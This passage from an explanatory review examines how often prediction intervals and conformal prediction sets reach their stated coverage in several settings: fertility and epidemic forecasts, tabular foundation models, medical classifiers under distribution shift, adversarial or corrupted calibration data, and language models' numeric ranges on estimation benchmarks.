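Results for groups of populations are stronger evidence of local faults. Ciganda and colleagues also tested BayesTFR, the Bayesian model behind the United Nations projections, and found that its overall coverage was close to nominal too. But among populations that started with 1.5 to 2.1 births per woman, 19.6% of observations fell below its 80% intervals, almost twice the expected 10%. By the last five forecast years, coverage in this group was about 63%. BayesTFR assumes that fertility will recover from low levels, and its forecasts for these populations were too high.

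Overall scores also may not show a problem of this size. Ciganda and colleagues fitted a simpler regression with and without a penalty that smooths its coefficients across forecast years. The penalty improved the overall validation score by only 0.6%, but for populations with very low fertility, it raised the coverage of 80% intervals in years 11 to 15 from 61.8% to 79.6%.

### Tabular models across many datasets

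A *tabular foundation model* is a network already trained on many tables, often synthetic ones. The user gives it rows with known outcomes as context, and it predicts the outcomes of new rows without further training. One such model, TabPFN, outputs probabilities for thousands of small ranges of outcome values, and another, TabICL, outputs 999 quantiles.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TabReliBench*, compared 12 model configurations on 81 regression datasets. Seven were tabular foundation models and five were older methods. They randomly split each dataset's rows in half five times, using one half for training and the other for testing.

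To look for local failures, Zhao and colleagues measured *worst-slab coverage*. A slab is a range of one feature, or a group of its categories, that contains at least a fifth of the cases. They found the slab with the lowest coverage in half of the test rows, then measured its coverage in the other half so that chance in choosing the slab would not lower the result.

At the 90% level, the typical coverage of the foundation models was close to nominal both overall and in the worst slab, with fairly narrow intervals. Their worst-slab coverage was still lower than their overall coverage, as it was for every configuration. The older methods failed in different ways:

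- BART, a Bayesian model that adds up many small decision trees, had worst-slab coverage near 90%, but only because its intervals were much wider and its overall coverage was too high.
- RealMLP, a neural network, had too little coverage overall and a larger shortfall in the worst slab.
- XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, had severe undercoverage on both measures even though its intervals were the widest on average.

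XGBoost's result shows that average interval width is a poor guide to coverage, because extra width on the wrong cases doesn't prevent misses. Accuracy is also a poor guide, because it depended on different properties of the data than coverage errors did. Across datasets, coverage errors were most closely related to the number of training rows and rows per feature.

Averaging more predictions doesn't reliably improve coverage either. When Zhao and colleagues increased the number of ensemble members from 1 to 32, all seven foundation models improved on a proper score for the whole predicted distribution, but only three improved on a direct measure of calibration. That measure is the largest gap between a predicted percentile's stated level and the share of outcomes below it.

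Park, Park and Chang (2026), in *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models*, found clearer undercoverage on three real datasets. They tested TabPFN and TabICL at the 95% level, first with all 1,536 labelled rows as context and no calibration, then with 512 rows as context and the other 1,024 for conformal calibration. They also sorted the test cases into ten groups with similar features and averaged the absolute gap between each group's coverage and 95%, weighted by group size.

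| Dataset | Model | Coverage, before → after | Average group gap in points, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal rankings | TabPFN | 91.5% → 94.8% | 3.7 → 1.7 |
| Journal rankings | TabICL | 92.9% → 94.9% | 2.8 → 1.7 |
| Anime scores | TabPFN | 88.5% → 95.0% | 6.6 → 2.4 |
| Anime scores | TabICL | 91.4% → 95.0% | 4.2 → 2.5 |
| Insurance claims | TabPFN | 92.9% → 94.9% | 2.2 → 1.5 |
| Insurance claims | TabICL | 93.8% → 95.1% | 1.5 → 1.6 |

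Before calibration, TabPFN's intervals missed 11.5% of the anime scores, more than twice the stated 5%. This is consistent with the results of Zhao and colleagues, who report medians across 81 datasets, because a model can have nearly correct coverage on a typical dataset and much lower coverage on another. They also found some undercoverage in two versions of TabPFN.

Calibration corrected the average coverage but did not remove all of the group gaps. With ten equal groups, chance alone would produce gaps of roughly 0.8 points on the journal and insurance data and 0.9 points on the anime data. The measured gaps are about two to three times as large.

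Calibration also takes rows away from the context. On one synthetic dataset, TabICL's overall coverage moved from 94.2% to 95.3% after calibration, slightly closer to the target, but its average error in conditional coverage rose from 3.0 to 3.4 points. When Park and colleagues kept the context at 512 rows, calibration reduced this error from 4.3 points to 3.4, so the increase in the first comparison came from the smaller context.

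Other tests confirm that conformal methods can leave coverage too low for some groups of cases. Zhao and colleagues tried nine methods, including some that adapt the correction to each case, and none consistently improved worst-slab coverage. Calibrating BART narrowed its intervals and brought overall coverage close to 90%, but worst-slab coverage fell because those cases had needed the extra width. In *Conformalized Percentile Interval* (2026), five conformal methods all undercovered the same quarter of one dataset's cases.

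The ranking of models is less settled. In *High Performance, Low Reliability*, De Melo Costa, Popineau and colleagues (2026) compared models on 112 datasets and found that tabular foundation models had lower conditional coverage than boosted trees, the family that includes XGBoost, when both used conformal prediction. They used a classification measure of predictive performance, so their results can't be compared directly with the intervals in Zhao and colleagues' regression tests. Tabular foundation models that do well on one task may not do well on another.

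### What a random split leaves out

Zhao and colleagues excluded time series and split each dataset at random, which makes the training and test rows exchangeable. Measuring average coverage on such a split is still a real test of a model without calibration, and XGBoost failed it. For a conformal method, the theorem already implies that average coverage will be close to nominal or higher, so measuring it mainly checks that the code works. Only the results for groups and the widths of the intervals give information about the method.

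Random splits also put related cases in both the training and test data. If a hospital splits its surgical records this way, the same surgeons appear in both. The measured coverage then applies to new operations by those surgeons, and may overstate coverage for a surgeon who joins next year. Holding out all operations by some surgeons would directly test coverage for new surgeons.

When data change over time, a random split can let a model train on data from the period it is meant to predict. The recurrent network, BayesTFR and the smoothed regression all predicted that fertility would rise after 2006 in Hong Kong, Macao, Taiwan and South Korea, but it fell in all four. If Ciganda and colleagues had assigned country-years to training and testing at random, the models would have trained on part of that decline before predicting the rest.

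## Measured coverage after the data change

Many experiments that test coverage on changed data use classifiers, which choose among categories. These experiments therefore measure how often a prediction set, which is a list of labels, contains the true label.

### Prediction sets

Split conformal prediction builds a *prediction set* the same way it builds an interval, using a score for how badly a label fits the case. The simplest score is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives the label. The cutoff is the k-th smallest score among the true labels of the calibration cases, and the set contains every label with a score at or below the cutoff.

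Suppose the cutoff is 0.8, so a label needs a probability of at least 20% to be included in the set. If a classifier assigns a skin lesion probabilities of 70% for a mole, 25% for melanoma and 5% for a wart, the set is {mole, melanoma}. The number of labels corresponds to an interval's width. A set can also be empty, which always counts as a miss. If the classifier did so well on the calibration cases that the cutoff is 0.1, a label needs at least 90%, and the set for this lesion is empty.

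Another common method, *adaptive prediction sets*, scores each label by adding its probability to those of all more likely labels. The mole then scores 0.70, melanoma 0.95 and the wart 1.

When there are only two labels, coverage is a poor measure of how useful the prediction sets are. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) describes two ways to reach 90% coverage. One system could give the correct label alone in 80% of cases and both labels in 10%. Another could give both labels in 90% of cases and never give the correct label alone.

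### Sales orders in 2020

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, tested 90% prediction sets on eight tasks from a supply-chain benchmark. Each task is to predict one field of a sales order, such as its payment terms. Lee trained LightGBM decision-tree models on orders from before February 2020 and calibrated them on half of the orders from February to July 2020. Lee then measured coverage on the other half and on later orders. The results are averages over 50 models per task that differ only in random seed. The last column comes from a control test that used only orders from 2018 and 2019.

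| Field to predict | Possible labels | Coverage, February–July 2020 | Coverage after July 2020 | Fall in the control test, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% | 0.0 |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% | 0.5 |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% | 2.0 |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% | 1.5 |
| Delivery terms, single item | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% | 0.6 |
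| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% | 1.8 |
| Delivery terms, whole order | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% | 1.2 |
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 |

The calibration sets had at least 35,000 orders each, so an unlucky calibration sample can't explain the collapses. The control test suggests that the passage of time alone doesn't explain them either. It can't prove that the pandemic was the cause, because any other change to these records in 2020 would look the same. The calibration orders also date from the first months of the pandemic, so the table compares those months with the period that followed, rather than comparing the periods before and after COVID-19 began.

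Lee attributes the three collapses to too much reliance on one input. In those tasks, the most important input accounted for 47% to 54% of total input importance, compared with 24% to 29% for plant and the two delivery-terms tasks. For shipping condition and sales group, that input was the order's document number, and the training and later orders shared almost no document numbers. Sales office also relied heavily on one input (43%), but Lee says it avoided a collapse because the sales organisations in the records stayed mostly the same.

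The paper's appendix casts some doubt on this account. It includes the sales organisation among the inputs whose old and new values do not overlap, and its list of inputs for these tasks has no document number.

Lee describes the models in the collapsed tasks as "confidently wrong", yet their accuracy rose after July 2020, by 12 points for shipping condition, 4 for payment terms and 1 for sales group. The scoring rule may partly explain this mismatch. Lee used adaptive prediction sets, so a correct label with a probability of 98% scores 0.98 and, if the rule is applied strictly, is left out of the set when the cutoff is lower. In one of the shipping-condition models, the true label's average score rose from 0.54 in the calibration data to 0.98 later. Some of the misses may therefore be cases where the model was confident and correct. If so, always keeping the most likely label in the set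 would have prevented them.

Coverage also depended on the random seed. For shipping point, average coverage fell to 72.7%, but the median model still had 89.9%, so most models kept their coverage while a minority lost much of it. Coverage in early 2020 did not show which models would fail, because it was close to 91% for nearly all of them.

The type of model mattered at least as much. Coverage for shipping condition fell by 72 points with LightGBM, 47 with XGBoost, 16 with a random forest and only 1 with CatBoost. For shipping point, it fell by 80 points with XGBoost, 62 with CatBoost and 18 with LightGBM. Lee ran the other tree methods with a single seed, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. Still, if one model keeps its coverage on a task, that doesn't mean another will.

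Retraining every quarter raised coverage by 19 points for shipping condition and 16 points for payment terms, but both stayed far below 90%. Coverage for sales group rose only from 0.0% to 2.2%. These results come from one seed, and none is statistically significant after correction for testing three tasks. Adaptive conformal inference, which widens the sets after each miss, recovered 48 to 72 points of coverage, but it made the sets very large. For sales group, they contained 74% to 89% of the 459 possible labels, or at least 340 labels for one order.

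Standard tests for distribution shift could not predict which tasks would fail, because they flagged all eight, including sales office. Lee proposes checking whether one input has more than 40% of the total importance. On eight other datasets, this rule flagged one of the two failures and raised no false alarms. This is weaker evidence for the rule than it seems, because four of those datasets had no real shift and would have kept their coverage anyway.

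### New clinics, scanners and patients

Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks to find tumours in tissue slides from three clinics, and calibrated prediction sets on 1,000 images. Coverage matched the nominal level on new images from the same clinics, but fell short on images from two other clinics. It also fell short when they changed only how many of the test images from the original clinics had tumours, even though these images were similar to those the networks had trained on.

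Their results on photographs of skin lesions show how this can happen. Overall coverage was correct, but the sets contained the right label too often for ordinary moles and too rarely for the other six conditions, including melanoma. A clinic that sees fewer ordinary moles would get lower coverage from the same system. A change like this is easy to overlook because each image looks normal.

Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the two new clinics restored coverage, but only on average. Zhou and colleagues tested their audit models on a mixture of 90% familiar images and 10% images with blurring, noise or other corruption. Every method they tried reached 90% coverage overall, but ordinary conformal sets still missed the true label too often on images that the original classifier handled badly. Sets that used an audit model missed less often on those images and were no larger on average.

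The most detailed record from pathology is Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues' *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (2022). They trained a system to detect cancer in prostate biopsies from a Swedish screening trial, set the confidence level of its prediction sets at 99.9%, and tested it on 794 biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners. The sets left out the true label for one biopsy. They gave a single correct label for 78% of biopsies and both labels for the other 22%, which would go to a pathologist. Without prediction sets, the system made 14 errors.

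One miss in 794 biopsies is consistent with a 99.9% claim, but it supports only "at least 99.4%" at 95% confidence. The 794 biopsies came from 123 men, so the supported figure is lower if biopsies from the same man tend to share errors. The guarantee was also weaker than 99.9%. Olsson and colleagues calibrated separately on 366 cancer cases and 471 benign ones, but ruling out a label at 99.9% requires at least 999 calibration cases with that label. With 366 cancers, a new cancer has a 1 in 367 chance of looking less typical than all of them, so the strongest possible guarantee for cancers was about 99.7%.

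They then changed only the scanner. They had digitised 449 slides on both of their scanners, so they could train on images from one and test the same slides on the other. The sets were valid on the familiar scanner, but on the new one the error rate exceeded the claimed rate at every level they checked. The sets also failed on slides from two hospitals with their own laboratories and scanners. A standard statistical test detected the difference with only 49 slides from the new scanner, 10 from one hospital and 12 from the other.

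Among 179 biopsies of rare cancers and harmless conditions that resemble cancer, the system alone made 44 errors, while the prediction sets missed the correct label only 3 times. That miss rate of 1.7% is still 17 times the stated 0.1%. The sets missed so few mostly because 143 of them included both labels, and a set with both labels can't miss.

Olsson and colleagues see this as a safety feature, because unusual cases produce large sets and go to a person for review. Other systems' sets have been too small to maintain coverage on new data. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five classifiers to detect chronic kidney disease with data on 400 people from a hospital in India, 62.5% of whom had the disease. Coverage of the 90% sets ranged from 80% to 98% on held-out patients from that dataset, but fell to between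 21% and 25% on 97 patients from a hospital in Boston.

The Boston test was deliberately harsh. Only 24% of those patients had the disease, and 7 of the 24 inputs were missing, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from the Indian data. The test can't separate the effect of the low disease rate from that of the missing inputs, but it does show what failure can look like to a user. Logistic regression gave every patient exactly one label, with no sign of doubt, and was right for 23.7% of them. That matches the share who had the disease, as would happen if it had labelled everyone as ill. XGBoost gave an empty set to 53% of patients, which a careful user could read as a warning. When it did give a label, it was right only about half the time.

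Set size is therefore an unreliable sign of unfamiliar data. Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, reached a similar conclusion with cervical smears from Kenya. They tried three ways of making prediction sets with three networks. The sets reflected ambiguity, where experts disagreed about an image, better than they detected images unlike the training data. This makes sense because a classifier's probabilities show which known labels seem to fit an image, and an unfamiliar image can still strongly resemble one of them.

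### A language model calibrated on school mathematics

A language model can produce a prediction set if it answers the same question many times. Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *C-GRPO*, treat the frequency of each answer as its probability and apply the adaptive method. Their purpose is to save computing time during training, by stopping once the set contains a single answer. They also tested what happens to coverage when the questions change. They trained and calibrated Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, on school mathematics, with a nominal level of 88%:

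| Test questions | Coverage | Estimated distance from calibration questions | Lower bound based on that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 0.00 | 87.5% |
| Competition algebra | 83.6% | 0.06 | 81.5% |
| Mixed competition mathematics | 76.8% | 0.15 | 72.5% |
| Graduate-level science | 70.4% | 0.29 | 58.5% |

The miss rate on mixed competition mathematics roughly doubled, from 12% to 23%. Each test had 200 to 400 questions, so chance could explain much of the small loss of coverage on algebra, but not this larger one.

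Coverage stayed above the lower bound each time, which Fayyazi and colleagues say confirms that their method is robust. The bound is the nominal level minus the total variation distance between the two kinds of question. But they estimated this distance from a few summary features, such as how often the model solves the questions and how many words they share with the calibration questions. Hardly any question could be both a school word problem and a graduate science question, so the true distance must be close to 1, and at that distance the bound guarantees nothing.

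The science figure is also doubtful. A set can contain the right answer only if the model produced it at least once, unless the cutoff is so loose that it accepts every answer. The paper sets its coverage targets from the share of questions that the model can solve within 32 tries, and its initial target for these science questions implies a share of about 57%. That share is for the model before training, but training on school mathematics seems unlikely to have raised it above 70%. Coverage on these questions may well have been lower than reported.

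### Epidemic forecasts at turning points

The largest record of how intervals perform in real use comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts of reported cases from universities, companies and government groups, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a combined forecast. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) evaluated 9.7 million of these forecasts, made one to four weeks ahead. The forecasting methods ranged from models of disease transmission to machine learning, and their intervals had no conformal guarantee.

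Over the whole period, most teams' 95% intervals contained the outcome less than 95% of the time, and in the worst case 23% of the time. No team's 50% intervals contained it more than 36% of the time at any geographic scale.

The intervals failed mostly in the weeks when people most needed a forecast. Coverage of 95% intervals fell below 50% as cases climbed in the winter wave of 2020, the Delta wave and the Omicron wave. In November 2020, even the combined forecast for the next week, generally the most reliable one available, had coverage below 50%. Teams tended to predict too few cases while an epidemic grew and too many while it shrank. The CDC posted its last case forecasts in December 2021, and case counts in most places fell outside the 95% interval at every forecast length.

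(Although there were millions of forecasts, a wave reaches much of the country at about the same time, so the result for growth phases really rests on three waves. The same failure in all three is still strong evidence.)

The Hub's baseline model simply predicted that cases over the next month would stay at last week's level, which is wrong whenever cases are rising or falling. It still scored better than most of the teams in those periods, and Lopez and colleagues attribute this entirely to its wider intervals. The teams often predicted the direction of the change better, but they were too confident about its size.

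One team came close to nominal coverage in every phase. Its forecast, LNQ-ens1, combined three machine learning models, with weights adjusted by hand each week. But the team stopped submitting in June 2021, so it made no forecasts for the Delta and Omicron waves, two of the three in which the others failed.

Influenza forecasts have shown a milder version of the same problem. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* covers the CDC's forecasts of hospital admissions:

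| Season | Coverage of 95% intervals, one week ahead | Four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 89.6% | 83.7% |
| 2022–23 | 85.7% | 77.9% |

These figures are for the combined forecast. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that only one model had coverage above 80% during the steep rise and peak at the end of 2022. That model's name suggests that it relied on human judgment.

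Good coverage is possible in this field. In *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, 90% intervals often had close to 90% coverage for several diseases, although coverage for influenza dropped in mid-November, when admissions rose earlier than expected. In *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response*, forecasts regularly predicted peaks much higher than the real ones. The intervals in its examples were still wide enough to contain the real peaks, and one was extremely wide.

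*Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting* reports that its method's coverage on the US COVID-19 data roughly matched the nominal level but was slightly low for intervals of 80% and above. That result pools all weeks and states, so it doesn't show the method's coverage during growth phases.

### Inputs that someone has altered

An attacker can make changes to an image that are too small to notice but lead the classifier to give the true label a low probability. The calibration images have no such changes, so the conformal guarantee doesn't apply. In the worst case, coverage falls to the share of images on which the attack fails. The total variation bound doesn't help either, because if the attacker alters every image, the distance between the old and new image distributions can be 1 even though the images look the same.

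*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) measured coverage on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. When the calibration images were clean but the test images had been altered by attacks, ordinary prediction sets no longer contained the correct category as often as claimed, while two provably robust versions still did. Classifiers that add random noise to each image before classifying it also resisted the attacks somewhat, even without further correction.

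A provably robust set is guaranteed to have the stated coverage for any change up to a fixed size. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) explains that the usual approach calculates the best score each label could have had before an attack of that size, and keeps the label if that score passes the cutoff.

Protection against attacks requires larger sets and wider intervals, and the increase depends on how far an attack can move the scores. In the skin lesion example, a label needed a probability of at least 20% to be included. If an attack could lower a probability by up to 15 points, the set would have to keep every label with at least 5%, and would grow from two labels to all three. If the hospital's margin is 31 minutes and an attack could shift the predicted operation time by 10, the margin has to grow by about a third, to 41 minutes. This allowance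 applies to every case, whether or not anyone is attacking. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* uses networks whose outputs can change only slowly as the input changes, so the allowance can be smaller.

Calibrating on altered inputs is a simpler defence. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studies how coverage depends on the strength of the attacks simulated in calibration and of those faced in use, and gives conditions under which coverage stays within a chosen tolerance. The defence helps only if the defender can roughly guess the real attack's strength. The paper also found that training the classifier on altered inputs made the prediction sets smaller, so robustness doesn't always require larger sets.

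An attacker may also make prediction sets useless without lowering coverage. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an attack that makes the sets as large as possible. A test of coverage alone would not detect it, since larger sets miss the true answer less often. If a hospital sends every uncertain case to a doctor, such an attack could give doctors more cases than they can handle.

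### Corrupted calibration data

Someone who can tamper with the calibration set can lower coverage without changing the new cases. With 100 calibration cases, the margin for a 90% interval is the 91st smallest error. If ten of the cases are fakes with an error of zero, the margin becomes the 81st smallest error among the 90 real cases. By the rank argument, average coverage is then 81/91, or 89%, only slightly below the intended 90%. If a share f of the calibration cases are such fakes, the miss rate rises from α to about α/(1 − f), so it doubles only when half of the cases are fake.

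An attacker who can edit existing records does more harm. If the attacker changes the ten largest errors to zero, the margin becomes the 81st smallest of the original 100 errors, and average coverage drops to 81/101, or about 80%.

An attacker can make the intervals uselessly wide even more easily. If ten of the 100 cases are fakes with enormous errors, only 90 are genuine, so the 91st smallest error comes from a fake and the attacker controls the width of every interval.

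A user who knows an upper limit on the number of corrupted cases can allow for them. If at most 50 of 1,000 cases are corrupt, using the 951st smallest error instead of the 901st keeps average coverage at 90% or more, even if an attacker has set the 50 largest errors to zero. If no cases are corrupt, coverage averages 95%, and with normally distributed errors the intervals are 19% wider than necessary. But this defence makes it easier for an attacker to widen the intervals, because 50 enormous fake errors are now enough to control the width, instead of 100.

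Corrupt training data threatens coverage less, because the guarantee holds even for a bad model if the calibration cases are clean and resemble the new ones. The exception is a hidden trigger, such as a small mark on an image that makes the model fail. The calibration images don't have the mark, so their errors look normal, and the margin based on them is far too small for a marked image.

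## Language models' ranges for quantities that are already known

A language model can write an interval for almost any quantity without a dataset, but nothing guarantees that its intervals will contain the true value as often as it claims. Quantities with known values are convenient for testing these intervals because a tester can score every answer immediately.

### Keeping the answer out of reach

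In the simplest test, the prompt contains a question, a confidence level and a format for the answer. Hobor and colleagues, for example, asked for "three numbers: value, lower, upper". A program then extracts the numbers from the reply and checks whether the known value lies between the lower and upper bounds.

The test should use questions whose answers did not appear in the model's training data. A model that has memorized the population of France can give a tiny range that contains the figure at any confidence level. A test full of such questions mostly measures memory, and it will overstate how often the model's ranges contain the truth when it has to estimate.

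Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OPENESTIMATE*, test models on statistics that probably nobody has published, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers. They filter a public dataset by up to three randomly chosen conditions and average what remains. One question asks for the average weight of US adults with diabetes whose blood mercury lies within a given range. A model that knows about diabetes and body weight can work towards an estimate. Renda and colleagues kept a combination of conditions only if it changed the average by at least 5%.

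Hobor and colleagues also computed their answers from raw data. The other two tests described below use answers that are publicly available.

### Ranges in powers of ten

Epstein and colleagues built FermiEval, released in October 2025, from questions that American school students answer in Science Olympiad contests. The test set has 500 questions. Each requires a rough estimate of a quantity, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, and the reference answer is a power of ten. The prompt requires two whole numbers, L and U, such that the range from 10^L to 10^U is a confidence interval at the stated level. L and U may be equal if the model's confidence in a single power of ten is high enough.

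The main results are for small, cheap models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Grok model (the text names Grok 3 Mini, the results table a version of Grok 4). On average, their 99% ranges contained the reference answer only about 65% of the time. For GPT-4o-mini, coverage hardly depended on the level requested:

| Level requested | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 90% | 63% |
| 95% | 59% |
| 99% | 64% |

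With 500 questions, each of these figures has a standard error of about 2 points, so the differences between them could easily be due to chance. A user who asked GPT-4o-mini for 99% intervals instead of 90% intervals would have gained essentially nothing.

Having to answer in whole powers of ten doesn't explain the shortfall. A model that can't match the nominal level exactly should choose the next wider range, which would push coverage above that level. The questions and answers are public, but that doesn't explain the shortfall either, because if a model had memorised them, its ranges would have contained the right answer more often.

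Errors in the reference answers are a more serious worry. Pennsylvania covers about 46,000 square miles and a penny is three quarters of an inch across, so covering the state takes at least 3 × 10^14 pennies, but the reference answer is 10^13. A model that correctly answered "10^14 to 10^15" would be marked wrong. If 34% of the reference answers were wrong and always fell outside the ranges, a perfectly calibrated model would appear to have coverage of 59%, 63% and 65% at the three levels, close to GPT-4o-mini's results.

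It seems unlikely that a third of the answers are wrong, and one bad example can't show how common such errors are. The size of the misses also suggests that they come mainly from the model's errors. GPT-4o-mini's average interval score at the 99% level was 237.6. Since the score multiplies the distance of each miss by 200, nearly all of that total must come from misses, which average a little over three powers of ten each. That is much more than the error in the penny answer, although a few enormous misses could account for much of the average, because the answers run from 10^−100 to 10^100. Still, errors in the answers probably make the reported shortfall somewhat larger than the true one.

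These results are also a poor guide to larger models. Qin and Andriushchenko tested eleven models on forecasting, a different task, and the best model's 90% intervals contained the true value 79.1% of the time.

### Whole distributions

Renda and colleagues ask the model for a probability distribution instead of two endpoints. The model picks the type (normal, lognormal or beta) and sets its parameters, which implies an interval at every confidence level. Of the 178 statistics, 74 come from NHANES (a US health survey), 61 from PitchBook (a database of company funding) and 43 from job listings on Glassdoor. The researchers tell the model to express uncertainty about the true population figure, "not the variation across individual observations". Without that instruction, a model asked for the average weight of a group might describe how much people's weights differ, which is a far wider spread.

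The study tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's o4-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, and dropped the smallest from most of the analysis because it misread units. It reports how many true values fell within a given number of standard deviations of the model's mean, but not coverage at 90% or 95%. For a normal distribution, about 95% should fall within two standard deviations. The best models captured over 80% within that range on the health and job statistics, but needed three standard deviations to capture over 80% on company funding.

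That is a shortfall of up to 15 points, much smaller than FermiEval's. Renda and colleagues found overconfidence on the health and funding data but underconfidence on the Glassdoor data. They also checked which quarter of each distribution contained the truth. Each quarter should contain it 25% of the time, but for every model the lowest quarter contained it more often than that, so the models tended to guess too high. On company funding, the highest quarter also contained it too often in some cases, as happens when distributions are too narrow.

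Renda and colleagues compared the models' estimates with averages of small random samples of rows from the real data. Estimates from o4-mini were closer to the truth than the average of five rows for 74% of the health statistics, 51% of the funding statistics and 37% of the job statistics. Against the average of 30 rows, they were closer for 38% of the health statistics and 9% of the job statistics. So the models often had little information about these quantities, and a distribution that reflected this would have been wide.

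The width of a distribution was also an unreliable guide to its error. On the health data, a model's wider distributions tended to have larger errors. On the other two sources, this link was weak or absent, so a user could not have identified the more accurate estimates by choosing the narrow ones.

### Ranges for survey figures

The lowest coverage comes from an April 2026 study by Hobor and colleagues. They wrote 400 questions, 100 from each of four sources: an international personality survey, NHANES, a collection of national health statistics called NCD-RisC, and Glassdoor. Eleven models gave an estimate and a 95% interval for each question. Nine were reasoning models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the researchers ran these at up to three levels of reasoning effort.

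Coverage ranged from 9% to 44% across all combinations of model and reasoning effort. Larger models had higher coverage, with 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning made the ranges wider relative to the estimates but did not significantly change coverage.

Many replies contained no usable interval, mostly because the model refused or asked for clarification. Haiku gave none for about a quarter of the questions. Even if all its missing ranges had contained the true value, its coverage would have been only 32%. Missing answers distort comparisons of accuracy more than comparisons of coverage. At low effort, DeepSeek-Reasoner usually used its whole budget on reasoning and returned nothing, so 89% of its answers were invalid. Its median error on the rest was 5.9%, the lowest of any model. At high effort, it answered every question, and its median error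 was 24.2%.

In a small trial with 25 questions per source, access to web search made estimates worse more often than better, and it more than doubled Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error. The exact figures were not online, which makes this result less surprising.

### What "95% confidence interval" may have meant

Hobor and colleagues treat the ranges as expressing the model's own uncertainty, but their sample prompt for the personality survey asks for a "95% confidence interval". In a survey report, that phrase normally refers only to sampling error, the chance variation between samples. A model could have put a typical survey margin around its guess without considering how far off the guess might be.

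Survey margins are narrow. Hobor and colleagues required a minimum number of responses for each group, and give 500 as an example. For a true figure of 40%, a sample of 500 has a 95% margin of about 4.3 percentage points, and larger samples have smaller margins. Opus's median error was about 23% of the true value, or about 9 points for a figure of 40%. If Opus had put survey margins around its estimates, well over half of the ranges would have missed the true value, even if it could estimate its own uncertainty accurately. Its measured coverage of 42.6% is consistent with this explanation.

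This evidence fits plain overconfidence just as well. Under either explanation, the ranges are too narrow for the models' errors, and models with smaller errors give ranges that contain the true value more often. Better evidence has to come from tests where the two explanations predict different results.

The questions in FermiEval are about quantities that don't come from surveys, such as the number of pennies that would cover Pennsylvania, so they can't be misread as questions about sampling error. Coverage was still far too low. The wording of questions therefore can't be the whole explanation for narrow ranges in general, although the FermiEval models were weaker than most of those in the later study.

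Renda and colleagues found better coverage. They used two of the same sources, NHANES and Glassdoor, and explicitly told the models to express uncertainty about the population figure. For their best models, which were older than Opus 4.5, over 80% of true values fell within two standard deviations. It would be odd for newer models to be so much worse at judging their own uncertainty, but the instruction was not the only difference. The questions also differed, and asking for a distribution after detailed reasoning may have helped.

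Renda and colleagues asked o4-mini and GPT-4o for either the distribution's parameters, five percentiles, or a mean and standard deviation. The choice of format made no important difference. However, all three prompts included the instruction about the population figure, so this comparison can't show what happens without it.

On the NHANES questions about percentages in Hobor and colleagues' test, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. That gap is larger than any plausible survey margin. To cover it, a range would have had to allow for the model's poor knowledge of the subject. The models didn't give such ranges, whether because they failed to detect how poor their knowledge was or because they interpreted the questions as not asking for that uncertainty.

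The wording probably explains part of the very low coverage, but not all of it. Repeating the questions but asking for "a range that you are 95% sure contains the true percentage" would show how much. The cause matters less to people using the ranges, because they will expect a "95% confidence interval" around a model's guess to contain the true figure, and in this test it usually didn't.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) provides some evidence on recent models when the question does not include a survey. Models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 estimated success rates on cybersecurity benchmarks where the real results were known. Their "plausibility ranges" contained the true value in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. *Scalable Delphi* states that these ranges are not calibrated confidence intervals, so the figures can't count as undercoverage. But the estimates from GPT-5.1 and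 Opus 4.1 correlated very strongly with the real success rates, which shows that good estimates can come with ranges that often miss.

### Judging a range that is already fixed

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) reverse the task with a test called LifeEval, in which the tester sets the width of the range and the model supplies the confidence level. A typical question describes an American man who has lived to at least 25. The model estimates his age at death, then gives the probability that this estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the true value.

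The true probability comes from the US Social Security Administration's life tables. Let q(i) be the share of people reaching age i who die at that age, and S(i) the chance that the person in the question lives to age i. For a guess of k years and a margin of r, the probability of being right is

S(k − r) × q(k − r) + … + S(k + r) × q(k + r),

where S(i) is found by multiplying together the chances of surviving each year from the person's current age up to i. Suppose, in round figures, that 60% of 25-year-old men reach 77, and that 5% of those who reach 77, 78 or 79 die at that age. A guess of 78 with a margin of 1 year is then right with a probability of 3.0% + 2.9% + 2.7%, or about 8.6%. Because this is a probability and not a single hit or miss, each answer can be checked without any noise from how long one particular man happened to live.

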